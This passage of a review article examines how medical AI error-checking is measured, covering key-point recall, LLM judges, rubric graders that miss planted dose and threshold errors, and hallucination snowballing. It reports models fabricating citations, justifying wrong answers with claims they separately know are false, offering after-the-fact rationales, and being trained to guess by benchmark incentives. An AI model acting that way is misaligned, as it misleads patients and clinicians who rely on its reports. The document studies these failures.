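| GPT-4, version 0125 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 24.4 | 83.1 | not rated |
| HalluJudge | 84.9 | 77.4 | 32.1 | 86.4 | 93.7 |

GPT-4 version 1106 scores well above HalluJudge on BLEU-4, but the human raters preferred HalluJudge. The two versions of GPT-4 also differ by almost 16 points on BLEU-4, yet have the same BERTScore. ROUGE-L and BERTScore rank the three models in the same order as the human raters did, which is encouraging, but a random ranking of three models would match one time in six.

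GPT-4 (version 1106) wrote the reference explanations and was also one of the models tested. In the detection test, it agreed with only 79.5% of the labels. This may be because it had a sound reply for comparison when it annotated the spontaneous replies, but not during the test. HalluJudge was trained on these annotations, so its explanations would tend to resemble the references even where GPT-4 was wrong.

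The human rating is better evidence, but it covers localisation and explanation together, so a model that points to the right words but gives a poor reason could get the same rating as one that does the opposite. About 60% of the replies in HalluDial contain no hallucination. If the 3,200 items have the same mix, most of the ratings are for replies with no error to explain.

### A judge's rating

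A language model acting as judge can accept a correct explanation that is worded differently from the reference answer. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to grade answers to open questions in a large Chinese benchmark for medical AI. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 5. For questions about medicines, an answer with a lethal dose scores 0 and one with an obvious dosage error scores 2. An answer that agrees with most of the reference but omits general precautions scores 3. An answer that scores 4 might lack only a detail such as how to store the drug.

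Ding and colleagues wrote these instructions for grading answers to patients, but similar ones could be used to grade explanations of errors. If one explanation gave the correct paracetamol limit without mentioning the liver, and another mentioned the liver but put the limit at 10 tablets, the first would score about 3 under the rubric and the second 2 or less. This order is right because a wrong limit is more dangerous than a missing warning.

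A single number does not show what was wrong. A score of 3 can mean unclear dosage instructions or a missing precaution. Because the judge is prompted to write only the score, readers cannot tell whether the judge noticed a particular error.

Judges also need a rule for extra information. In MedBench v4, the judge's instructions are to deduct points for material beyond the scope of the reference, even if it is reasonable. An explanation that correctly added "ask whether she has liver disease" might therefore lose a point. But in *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the human raters were told not to penalise correct additions, so the same explanation could get different scores in the two versions.

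About 1,000 licensed medical professionals rated roughly a fifth of the items to check the v4 judge. Ding and colleagues report that the judge's agreement with these raters exceeded a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on "key tasks", but they do not name these tasks or report the agreement on the others.

### Counting key points

MedBench v4 adds a second measure for open questions, macro recall, which is key-point coverage averaged over all items. Clinicians first list the points that a good answer should contain, such as a diagnosis or a critical warning. For item *i*, TPᵢ is the number of points that the answer covers correctly, and FNᵢ is the number that it leaves out or gets wrong. With *N* items:

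recallᵢ = TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ)

macro recall = (recall₁ + recall₂ + … + recall_N) / *N*

For the paracetamol reply, experts might list three points: the reply wrongly allows 12 tablets, the limit is 8, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver. The table scores five possible explanations and adds F1 and precision, which here means the share of an explanation's claims that are true.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
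|---|---|---|---|
| A. "This dose looks high and could harm the liver." | 1/3 | 2/2 | 0.50 |
| B. "The limit is 8 tablets, not 12." | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| C. "The limit is 10 tablets, not 12. Too much can damage the liver." | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| D. "The limit is 8 tablets, not 12. Too much can damage the liver." | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| E. The same as D, plus five false objections | 3/3 | 3/8 | 0.55 |

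Suppose the five objections in E are that one tablet is too weak to work, that two at once is an overdose, that the gap between doses must be eight hours, that cold remedies never contain paracetamol, and that taking them with the tablets is safe. All five object to sound advice, and a doctor who believed the last two would delete a warning that protects the patient. E still has perfect recall because the recall formula has no term for false claims. Its scores differ from D's only in precision.

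Recall also gives B and C the same score, because FNᵢ counts a wrong point the same as a missing one. But B only omits the risk, while a patient who followed C could take 5 g of paracetamol a day. Precision also separates these two, but it still counts the false limit as one error among three claims, and a clinic might reasonably give C zero.

Coverage is good at exposing explanations that sound informed but lack the important fact. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026), a study of ten models on MedBench, includes a question about the definition of agranulocytosis, a severe shortage of a type of white blood cell. The two key points in the correct answer are the absolute neutrophil count and the cutoff of 0.5 billion cells per litre. One model wrote at length about causes, treatment and avoiding spicy food, but never gave the cutoff.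 Its answer would score at most one out of two on coverage, though the detail might impress a judge.

The study labels this answer a hallucination, though the missing cutoff better fits its own definition of an omission. Of the 11,909 errors it classified, 39.7% were omissions and 16.1% were hallucinations. Recall measures omissions directly, but it registers a hallucination only if the invented claim replaces a key point.

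The same study defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of unsupported statements divided by all the statements the model makes. In its example, a patient's history mentions only hypertension, but the model refers to "hypertension and diabetes", so one of the two conditions is unsupported and the rate is 50%. Precision in the table above is 100% minus a rate of this kind. Ding and colleagues calculate similar ratios in MedBench v5, with a separate one for invented numbers. A separate ratio would be useful for prescriptions, where one false dose among a dozen true statements would raise the overall rate only slightly.

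Precision is harder to measure in practice than recall because someone has to judge every claim in the explanation. A grader measuring recall only looks for the three points on the list. To measure precision, the grader also has to decide whether an objection to the four-hour gap is sound, and experts may not have anticipated that objection. Counting every claim outside the list as false would penalise true and useful additions.

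### Averages and matches

Macro recall gives each item equal weight, regardless of how many points it has. If a model covers 3 of 3 points in one item and 2 of 10 in another, its macro recall is the average of 100% and 20%, or 60%. Pooling the points would give 5 of 13, or 38%. Macro recall prevents a few items with many points from dominating the score, but it also makes each point count for much more in an item with few points than in an item with many.

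The score also depends on how strictly the grader matches points. In another example from *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, a question about the signs of intestinal tuberculosis has seven expected points, including abdominal pain, a change in bowel habits, low-grade fever and anaemia. The model's answer mentions fever, night sweats, weight loss, abdominal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and an abdominal mass. Exact matching of the English wording finds 3 of the 7 points (43%). A grader who accepts "fever" for low-grade fever, diarrhoea and constipation for a change in bowel habits, and the general signs of illness for "systemic symptoms" would find 6 (86%), with only anaemia missing.

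Length matters because a model can improve its coverage by mentioning everything that might be on the list. Ding and colleagues capped answers in MedBench v4 at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes this harder but leaves plenty of room for explanation E.

The designers of an error-checking test must also choose how to score errors that the model misses. Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 wrong replies, and its explanations for those 60 cover 80% of the key points. Its coverage is 80% over the flagged replies but 48% over all the wrong ones, counting each missed error as zero. The 80% measures the quality of the explanations a doctor would see, while the 48% also reflects how often the doctor would see none. MedHal's similarity score is calculated only over the errors a model flags, so a model could raise it by flagging only the easiest ones.

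### Verdict and coverage on the same replies

A test could combine these methods by asking for a verdict on each incorrect reply from a doctor and then measuring how many key points the explanation covers. None of the clinical datasets that Ding and colleagues list for MedBench v5 does this. Four of the datasets involve checking someone else's work, and the table gives the range of scores for the nine leading general models that the team tested in mid-2026.

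| Dataset | Task | Scoring | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRxCheck | Review a prescription, with multiple-choice and open questions | Accuracy, macro recall and a judge | 37–41 |
| MedChartQC | Check a clinical record for gaps and contradictions | Macro recall and a judge | 44–56 |
| MedReportQC | Check the report of a CT scan | F1, macro recall and a judge | 63–67 |
| MedReflect | Find the error in a clinical decision and improve it | A judge | 93–100 |

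MedRxCheck is the closest because it combines right-or-wrong questions with open ones. But its items are prescriptions rather than replies to patients, and it gives each model only one overall score. A model that scores 40 might be good at choosing the right option and poor at explaining, or the reverse. Separate averages for the two question types would still not show whether the model explained errors well in the cases where it gave the right verdict.

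The table's high scores for finding errors in clinical decisions and low scores for checking prescriptions are not directly comparable, because the tasks and scoring methods differ. A judge alone grades MedReflect, where Kimi K2.6 scored 99.7 and even MedGemma 1.5, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 77.9. On MedRxCheck, MedGemma scored 6.7. Every MedReflect case contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would object to a sound plan. It also no longer separates the nine leading models well, since they all score above 92.

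MedFact links verdicts and explanations more directly, but it grades each explanation only as a hit or a miss. Explanations B, C and D would all count as hits because each names the 12 tablets, even though C gives the patient the wrong limit. To add key points to such a test, experts would have to write down the correct fact and the risk for every error. Measuring precision would require checking the model's other objections too.

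### Explaining a term is not explaining an error

CMHE, the Chinese benchmark with the yes/no test on doctors' replies, also has a much larger test of explanation, with 38,576 questions about 9,909 diseases, medicines and medical tests. Dou and colleagues wanted to score free text without paying experts to read it, so they had each model try to recognise its own explanations:

1. The model answers a question about one term. For example, it might have to give the likely causes of POEMS syndrome, a rare disorder of the blood.
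2. Software replaces the term in the answer with a general label such as "a disease".
3. The same model reads the masked answer and picks the term from four options. Two of the wrong options are close to the right one in MeSH, a standard catalogue of medical terms, and the third is unrelated.

The model passes if it chooses "POEMS syndrome". Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, or 33% if the model can rule out the unrelated option.

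| Model | Medicines | Diseases | Medical tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 65.4% | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen | 60.1% | 61.7% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| Baichuan | 57.4% | 57.3% | 81.7% | 59.9% |

A model can pass the test despite producing inaccurate information, although Dou and colleagues write that it will fail. Suppose a model describes methotrexate as a drug that blocks the action of folic acid, is prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis, and is taken every day. Taking it daily could kill someone, because the dose should be weekly. The rest of the description still makes the drug easy to recognise, so the model would probably pass. It might even pass because of an error, if it made the same error when it wrote the text and when it read it.

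An accurate explanation can also fail. Many diseases share symptoms, and several drugs may treat the same disease, so a true description may fit more than one option. Dou and colleagues suggest this as a reason why models did better on medical tests, which have more distinctive procedures. The masked-term test therefore mostly measures whether an explanation is specific and consistent with what the model has learned, rather than whether it is correct.

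Explaining an error in a doctor's reply is a different task from answering a general question, even when both require the same facts. When asked about paracetamol in general, a model can choose what to mention and leave out anything it doesn't know. The doctor's reply already contains specific claims, so the model has to compare "12 tablets" with the limit of 8, notice the conflict and avoid marking the other sentences as wrong. A model may be able to state the limit when asked and still miss the error in the reply.

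CMHE's results suggest that a model can be good at explaining terms without being good at detecting wrong replies. Of the three models, ChatGPT explained terms best, but its yes/no verdicts on doctors' replies were close to chance. Qwen was the best at telling wrong replies from correct ones and second best at explaining terms. This is weak evidence at best, because both tests have flaws and cover only three models.

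In the more recent MedBench v5, the nine leading models scored between 78 and 87 on answering questions about medicines, and between 37 and 41 on reviewing prescriptions. Some of that gap may be due to differences in question format and scoring. Still, a hospital would be using the wrong test if it chose a prescription checker by how well it answers questions about medicines.

### Does the stated reason explain the verdict?

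An explanation can be correct without being the reason for the model's verdict. *MedHal* prompts the model to give its verdict before its explanation. Language models write from beginning to end, so unless a model reasons before it answers, its explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. The explanation may accurately describe what led to the verdict, or it may be a justification the model came up with afterwards.

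Dou and colleagues give an example that looks like the second case. They wrote a multiple-choice question with three correct answers and told ChatGPT to pick only one. It picked digital subtraction angiography, a way of imaging blood vessels, and justified this choice by claiming that another correct option, fluorescein angiography, is not commonly used for vascular disease. When they asked separately about that claim, ChatGPT said it was incorrect. They use the term "snowballing" for when a model commits to an answer and then makes further errors to stay consistent with it.

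The example is plausible but weak. It is a single conversation, and ChatGPT's verdicts in CMHE were so close to chance that its later rejection of the claim doesn't prove it could recognize the claim as false. Snowballing would still be a concern for error checkers, because a model that wrongly answers "yes, there is an error" must then explain an error that doesn't exist.

A stronger test is to change the fact that the explanation cites. If a model's explanation is that the paracetamol reply is wrong because it allows 12 tablets, the tester can change the 12 to 8 and run the model again. A model that still outputs "error" was probably not relying on the 12. If the verdict changes, the number mattered, but the model may just be reacting to large numbers. Trying several values would help to settle this, since a model that is using the limit should accept 8 and reject 9.

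The paired clinical notes that Zhang and Beheshti used come close to this design. When models flagged both the correct and incorrect versions of an English MedErrBench note, they usually objected to the decisive sentence in both, so their objections often didn't depend on the error.

MedBench v5 includes a narrower check of whether the evidence a model cites is real. In text-based cases, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro fabricated between 4% and 9% of their citations, depending on what information Ding and colleagues withheld, delayed or contradicted. But even a real test result may have had no effect on the model's diagnosis, just as a model can quote a real dose limit after flagging a reply for some other reason.

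Whether an explanation gives the model's actual reason for flagging a reply may not matter much to a doctor correcting that one reply, who can confirm the limit of 8 tablets on the packet. It matters more to someone deciding whether to let the model check the next thousand replies. A model that flags any mention of a daily maximum, and then generates a reason, will explain this error correctly but also invent errors in replies that have none.

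## Whether automatic graders notice the errors

Suppose a model explains that the paracetamol limit is 10 tablets, not 12. A score for that explanation is useful only if the grader can detect that 10 is also wrong. Most such graders are LLM judges, and many mark each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. *When Rubrics Fail*, by a team at the University of Oxford, tested in September 2026 whether rubric scores drop when an answer contains a medical error, and found that they usually didn't.

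### The same answers under three rubrics

The team's first experiment used MedHallu, where every question has a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Starting from the 1,000 expert-annotated questions, they dropped 510 whose correct answers made sense only next to the original abstract. That left 490 pairs, which three models graded under three rubrics:

- The generic rubric has 12 criteria that apply to any question, such as "The response must be medically accurate".
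- OpenRubrics, a rubric-writing model, produces about 8 criteria for each question, but its instructions ask for general principles.
- RubricHub, a longer process using several models, produces about 29 criteria per question, and most of them name a fact that the answer should state.

The graders saw one answer at a time. The team then compared the scores within each pair using the paired AUROC. If S(a⁺) is the score of the correct answer, S(a⁻) the score of the hallucinated one, and *N* the number of pairs:

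paired AUROC = (pairs where S(a⁺) > S(a⁻) + ½ × pairs where S(a⁺) = S(a⁻)) / *N*

If the correct answer scores higher in two of four pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, the result is (2 + ½) / 4 = 0.625. A grader that gave every answer the same score would get 0.5, and a grader that scored at random would get 0.5 on average. The formula is equivalent to ½ + (wins − losses) / 2, where wins and losses are shares of all pairs, so a result of 0.6 means the correct answer scored higher 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower.

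The table gives the result for all 490 pairs and then for the 195 hard ones.

| Grader | Generic rubric: all / hard | OpenRubrics: all / hard | RubricHub: all / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 / 0.397 | 0.626 / 0.513 | 0.785 / 0.736 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.649 / 0.500 | 0.658 / 0.582 | 0.817 / 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 / 0.641 | 0.669 / 0.580 | 0.826 / 0.792 |

With the generic rubric, Qwen3-14B preferred the hallucinated answer in 47% of the hard pairs and the correct one in 26%. With RubricHub's criteria, its performance was close to GPT-4.1's, presumably because the criteria supplied the facts needed to judge the answers.

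The team's conclusion that more specific rubrics separate the answers better holds for RubricHub, but OpenRubrics lowered GPT-4.1's result from 0.794 to 0.669. On the easy and medium pairs, GPT-4.1 did best with the generic rubric. A strong grader may do better with a general accuracy criterion than with criteria that cover the topic but don't contain the relevant fact.

RubricHub also had an advantage, because the team gave it the abstract that the correct answer came from. Few rubric-writers have a text that settles the question. A small model that only compared each answer with the abstract did about as well as RubricHub on the hard pairs.

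About 79% of RubricHub's criteria for the hard pairs check a specific fact. When the team removed these criteria, GPT-4.1's result on hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Some of the extra ties occurred because the rubric was shorter, with only about six criteria left per question. Removing the same number of criteria at random would have shown how many ties were due to length. Still, among criteria that at least one answer in a pair met, those that checked a fact distinguished the two answers about twice as often as the others.

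### Thirteen kinds of planted error

The team then used three benchmarks that already have rubrics. HealthBench, from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations, of which the team used 500. Each conversation has criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, most of which a doctor wrote for that conversation alone. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks that doctors might give a model at work. LiveMedBench collects real cases from online consultations, so its questions are the most like those a patient would send a doctor.

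OpenAI's o3 answered each question. Two other models, one of them GPT-5.6 Luna, decided which of 13 types of error could fit the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted one error at a time without seeing the rubric. Software checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that the error was of the right type, could affect care and read naturally.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers saw each pair, with the change highlighted. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. For example, both reviewers objected to an edit that replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin" in an answer about a child's ear infection. Aspirin can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children.

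The two reviewers of a pair agreed 69.2% of the time and disagreed most over invented evidence. One edit attached a made-up registry of 15,000 cases to a true statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to consent.

| Benchmark | Original answer scored higher | Same score | Answer with the error scored higher | Paired AUROC |
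|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

On all three benchmarks, the error most often made no difference to the score. Many of the cases in which the faulty answer scored higher may be noise, since 13% of the HealthBench pairs moved to a different column when GPT-4.1 graded them again with the same settings. Nobody had checked that o3's original answers were correct, so some of the "sound" versions may also have contained errors. But that wouldn't explain why adding another error so rarely lowered the score.

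The next table breaks the results down by type of error. Under-triage means telling a patient to wait who needs urgent care, and over-triage is the reverse. A threshold error gives the wrong cutoff for acting, such as a wrong blood pressure target. The second column is the share of reviews that judged the error able to change care, from only 18 reviews per type. The third is the share of faulty HealthBench answers for which none of the criteria written for that question concerned the altered content. (The thirteenth type, failing to ask for information, had only six HealthBench pairs.)

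| Error | Could change care | No relevant criterion | HealthBench AUROC | LiveMedBench AUROC | HealthBench Professional AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 0.846 | 0.680 | 0.531 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 0.774 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 0.761 | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.512 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.535 |
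| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.534 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 95% | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.506 |

Every reviewer thought the dose errors could change care, but a wrong dose lowered the HealthBench score in only 20% of pairs. It left the score unchanged in 68% and raised it in 12%. A reply that allowed 12 paracetamol tablets a day would most likely score the same as one that allowed 8.

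### Why the scores stayed the same

A doctor writing a rubric for a chest pain question can foresee that a good answer should mention emergency care, but it is much harder to foresee every number that a model might get wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that 66% of the faulty HealthBench answers had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, and that the types of error the criteria covered least were generally the ones that the scores did not reflect.

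Even that figure may overstate how well the rubrics cover the errors. For a dose error, the team counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug. "Recommends paracetamol for the pain" would count, even though a reply with a lethal dose would still meet it. This may be why the relevant criteria separated the two versions only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.616 for dose errors.

Longer rubrics alone don't solve the problem. HealthBench averages about 11 criteria per question and HealthBench Professional about 2, which probably explains some of the difference in ties. But within HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no higher AUROC, because the extra criteria were also more likely to break ties in favor of the wrong reply.

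A better grader helps with some errors. On a similar set of faulty answers, edited by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.656 overall and GPT-4.1 scored 0.608. The gap was much larger for additional diagnoses, where Gemini scored 0.780 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.512, though there were only 41 pairs. On threshold errors, both scored between 0.53 and 0.55, as did a third grader, GLM 5.2.

### Warning the grader, or letting it search

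The team added one criterion for each type of error, such as "the model cites a study, statistic or guideline that is fictional". With these criteria in its prompt, GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the answers with invented evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage errors and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. It still flagged only 30.8% of the wrong doses, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions.

GPT-4.1 was evidently reacting to the presence of a specific citation, so the 90.6% is poor evidence that it can recognise a fake. When the team replaced the invented studies with real ones, it flagged 29 of 30 studies from after 2024 as fabricated, in some cases because it treated 2026 as the future, along with 8 of 10 older ones. On o3's original answers, each criterion flagged fewer than 2%, apart from the one about failing to ask for information, which flagged about 45% and was useless. The low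 rate for fabricated studies probably means only that the original answers seldom cited specific studies.

The grader could also correctly mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right error. More than half of the answers with over-triage, a wrong treatment or a missed contraindication also triggered a criterion for some other error.

Searching for evidence worked better, catching about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs to which the HealthBench rubric had given equal scores. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, searched Google for each one and judged whether the results supported it. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those.

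It also flagged the original, unedited passage as unsupported 55.3% of the time. Some of those flags may be right, since nobody had verified the originals. If most are wrong, the method is close to unusable as it stands, because with one wrong passage in every 100, only about 1.4% of its flags would be correct. For thresholds, it flagged about 61% of the errors and 53% of the originals, so it barely distinguished between them.

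### Judges of mental-health replies

Other judges assess a reply without a list of facts to check it against. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, tested three of them on replies from mental-health chatbots. A reply that recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist, is an example of a hallucination. If someone has thoughts of self-harm, a reply that suggests talking to a friend but gives no crisis line is an omission.

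Each judge rated the severity of any problem from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 2 or higher as a flag. The figures here come from the paper's main results table, which differs in places from its text. The shares of sound replies that were flagged are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | Hallucinations caught | Replies without one flagged | Omissions caught | Replies without one flagged |
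|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 15% | 3% | 72% | 51% |
| o3 | 8% | 2% | 86% | 76% |

o3's accuracy on hallucinations was 94.3%, which sounds excellent. But the figures imply that only about 3.7% of the replies in its test contained one, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 96% of the time. On omissions the judges went the other way and complained about most replies, whether or not anything was missing.

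The human labels are also open to question. Clinicians, patients, carers and administrators produced them by unanimous agreement in groups of three, with a senior expert settling disputes. When Hussain and colleagues tested individual annotators against such labels, the average F1 was 0.536, even after excluding those below 0.2. Licensed mental-health providers scored 0.426 and members of the public 0.667. Some of the judges' misses may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a hallucination, though disagreement is unlikely to explain missing an invented drug.

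Detection improved when the researchers had a model rate replies on narrower questions, such as whether the reply named something that doesn't exist, instead of asking it whether the reply contained a hallucination. They then trained a conventional classifier on the ratings. This raised recall to 67%, with a precision of 77%, on a test in which about half the replies were faulty. In the full dataset, where the rate is 2%, only about 6% of the replies the classifier flagged would be faulty.

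### Judges of radiology summaries

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges the source text, whereas the judges in the mental-health study had nothing to check a reply against. Six models summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists about to read an abdominal scan. Eighteen radiologists, in groups of three, and six open models with 20 to 33 billion parameters rated the 180 summaries.

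The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The best judge scored 0.76 on relevance. On hallucinations, meaning anything in the summary that the record didn't support, the judges scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

Borisov and colleagues call this "rather low consistency", but it is probably worse than that. When W compares two sets of ratings, it is tied to *r*, the ordinary rank correlation between them:

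W = (1 + *r*) / 2

A W of 0.5 then means no correlation. The relevance result corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and the hallucination results to correlations between −0.26 and 0.10. This assumes that each comparison was between one judge and the radiologists' consensus, and that the calculation allowed for ties, which are unavoidable on a yes/no scale. If so, the judges' verdicts on hallucinations were almost unrelated to the radiologists'.

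The examples show both kinds of mistake. One summary added that a smoker "abuses alcohol", which was not in the record, and the judge accepted it. Another correctly reported a chest X-ray from 4 April 2025, but the judge wrongly marked it as missing from the record.

### Why other studies report high agreement

By contrast, MedFact's judge reached a kappa of 0.87, and MedBench v4's judge exceeded 0.82 on the benchmark's "key tasks". In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items.

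The judge's task explains much of the difference. MedFact's judge was told which words were wrong and only had to decide whether an explanation identified them. MedBench v4's judge had a reference answer. The mental-health judges had to find errors unaided. The radiology judges failed even with a source, but theirs was a record of 2,000 to 4,600 words, any part of which might be relevant to a given phrase, whereas a reference answer states the relevant fact directly.

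Automatic judges' agreement with experts also depends on the kind of fault. The radiology judges were much closer to the experts on relevance and completeness, which are properties of a whole text, than on individual invented details. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

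*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, lists at least six ways of measuring agreement, which can give very different impressions of the same judge. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested graders on 6,853 existing judgements by doctors of whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion.

| Grader | Agreement with doctors' consensus | Met criteria recognised | Unmet criteria recognised |
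|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

GPT-5 has the lowest overall agreement of the four, below a program that marks every criterion "met" without reading the answers, but it is the best at detecting when an answer fails a criterion. The significance of 95.4% agreement therefore depends on how many of the items the answers met. Kappa corrects for this and would be zero for the always-"met" program, so an imbalance between met and unmet items can't explain MedFact's kappa of 0.87.

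*Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between a judge's scores and doctors' scores on one set of clinical intake notes, but a judge could rank the notes much as doctors do and still miss one wrong dose in a good note. Using several judges doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on the same 50 items, and a majority vote that counted ties as passes didn't correct this.

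Agreement on individual criteria cannot reveal an error that the rubric leaves out. If no criterion mentions the dose, a doctor and an automatic grader can agree on every item and both give full marks to a reply that allows 12 tablets. When the Oxford team used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as graders, the two models agreed on 85% of individual criteria (kappa 0.71), but they agreed only 57% of the time on whether a planted error had lowered the score, raised it or left it unchanged (kappa 0.23).

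An explanation of a planted error is easier to score than a free answer, because the people who build the test know which fact is wrong and can put the correct fact in the rubric. The grader will probably still miss false objections to the rest of the doctor's reply, because they are additions to the expected answer, like the extra diagnoses and invented studies that usually went undetected with HealthBench's rubrics.

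## Consultations in which the model is the doctor

When the model is the doctor, it writes the reply itself instead of checking someone else's, and nobody has planted the errors. The evidence suggests that a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will write false ones. But a model that can tell them apart well enough to catch other people's errors may still write false statements itself.

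### From judging to writing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a link between the two abilities. They imagine a judging test in which half the statements are true and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it assigns it a probability above a set threshold. With *V* for the number of possible true statements and *E* for the number of plausible errors:

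share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes when judging − *V*/*E* − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after a model's initial training. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that misjudged 20% of statements about birthdays would therefore get at least about 40% wrong when writing them. If a model gives many true statements a low probability, the remaining probability goes largely to false statements, because there are far more of them.

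The formula gives only a minimum for how often a model writes errors. For a model that judges perfectly, that minimum is zero or less, so the formula doesn't show how often the model writes them. Kalai and colleagues argue that a good judge might still write errors because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who train models to score well on them are training the models to guess.

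This formula does not apply to medical detection scores. The proof concerns a model before its developers turn it into a chatbot, and it defines "judging" by the probability the model assigns to a statement, not by its answer to a question. The errors in medical tests are also far from random. ChatGPT misjudged 49% of the replies in CMHE, so the formula would predict that nearly everything ChatGPT writes is wrong.

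### Snowballing

A model can also write an error that it would recognise elsewhere, because it has already committed to a wrong answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, called this effect snowballing and tested it on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 non-medical yes/no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, the second about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

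GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime, then gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" (98% of the time for ChatGPT and 96% for GPT-4), before writing any working. Only 40% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of GPT-4's were right. When a model was wrong, it then justified its answer with a false claim. Asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

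These percentages have the same weakness as recall without specificity. The researchers asked only about false claims, so "no" was always the right answer, and a model inclined to say "no" would do well. They also picked questions that a model can't usually answer in one step, so the high error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors on senators and brought the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could separately identify as false, often because one bad step had led to another.

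Most leading models now reason before they answer, which should make mistakes like the prime-number one rarer. Errors can also snowball over a consultation, because the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation and are part of the input for each new one. A doctor model that wrongly tells a patient in its first reply to take up to 12 paracetamol tablets a day might base a week's pain plan on that number.

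### MHB: errors already in the conversation

*MHB*, the Medical Hallucination Benchmark (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests models by having them write the next reply in conversations with planted errors. It has 4,695 items, some based on HealthBench conversations and others on published case reports.

In one conversation, a patient has severe chest pain and is sweating. In the original version, the assistant says this could be a heart attack and tells the patient to call the emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home, and the patient asks for the best way to rest. A model that answers this question without correcting the earlier advice continues a dangerous mistake.

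The case reports keep their original text, and the false premise is in the question instead. One question about a man with blood in his urine asks how his tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist, should guide treatment.

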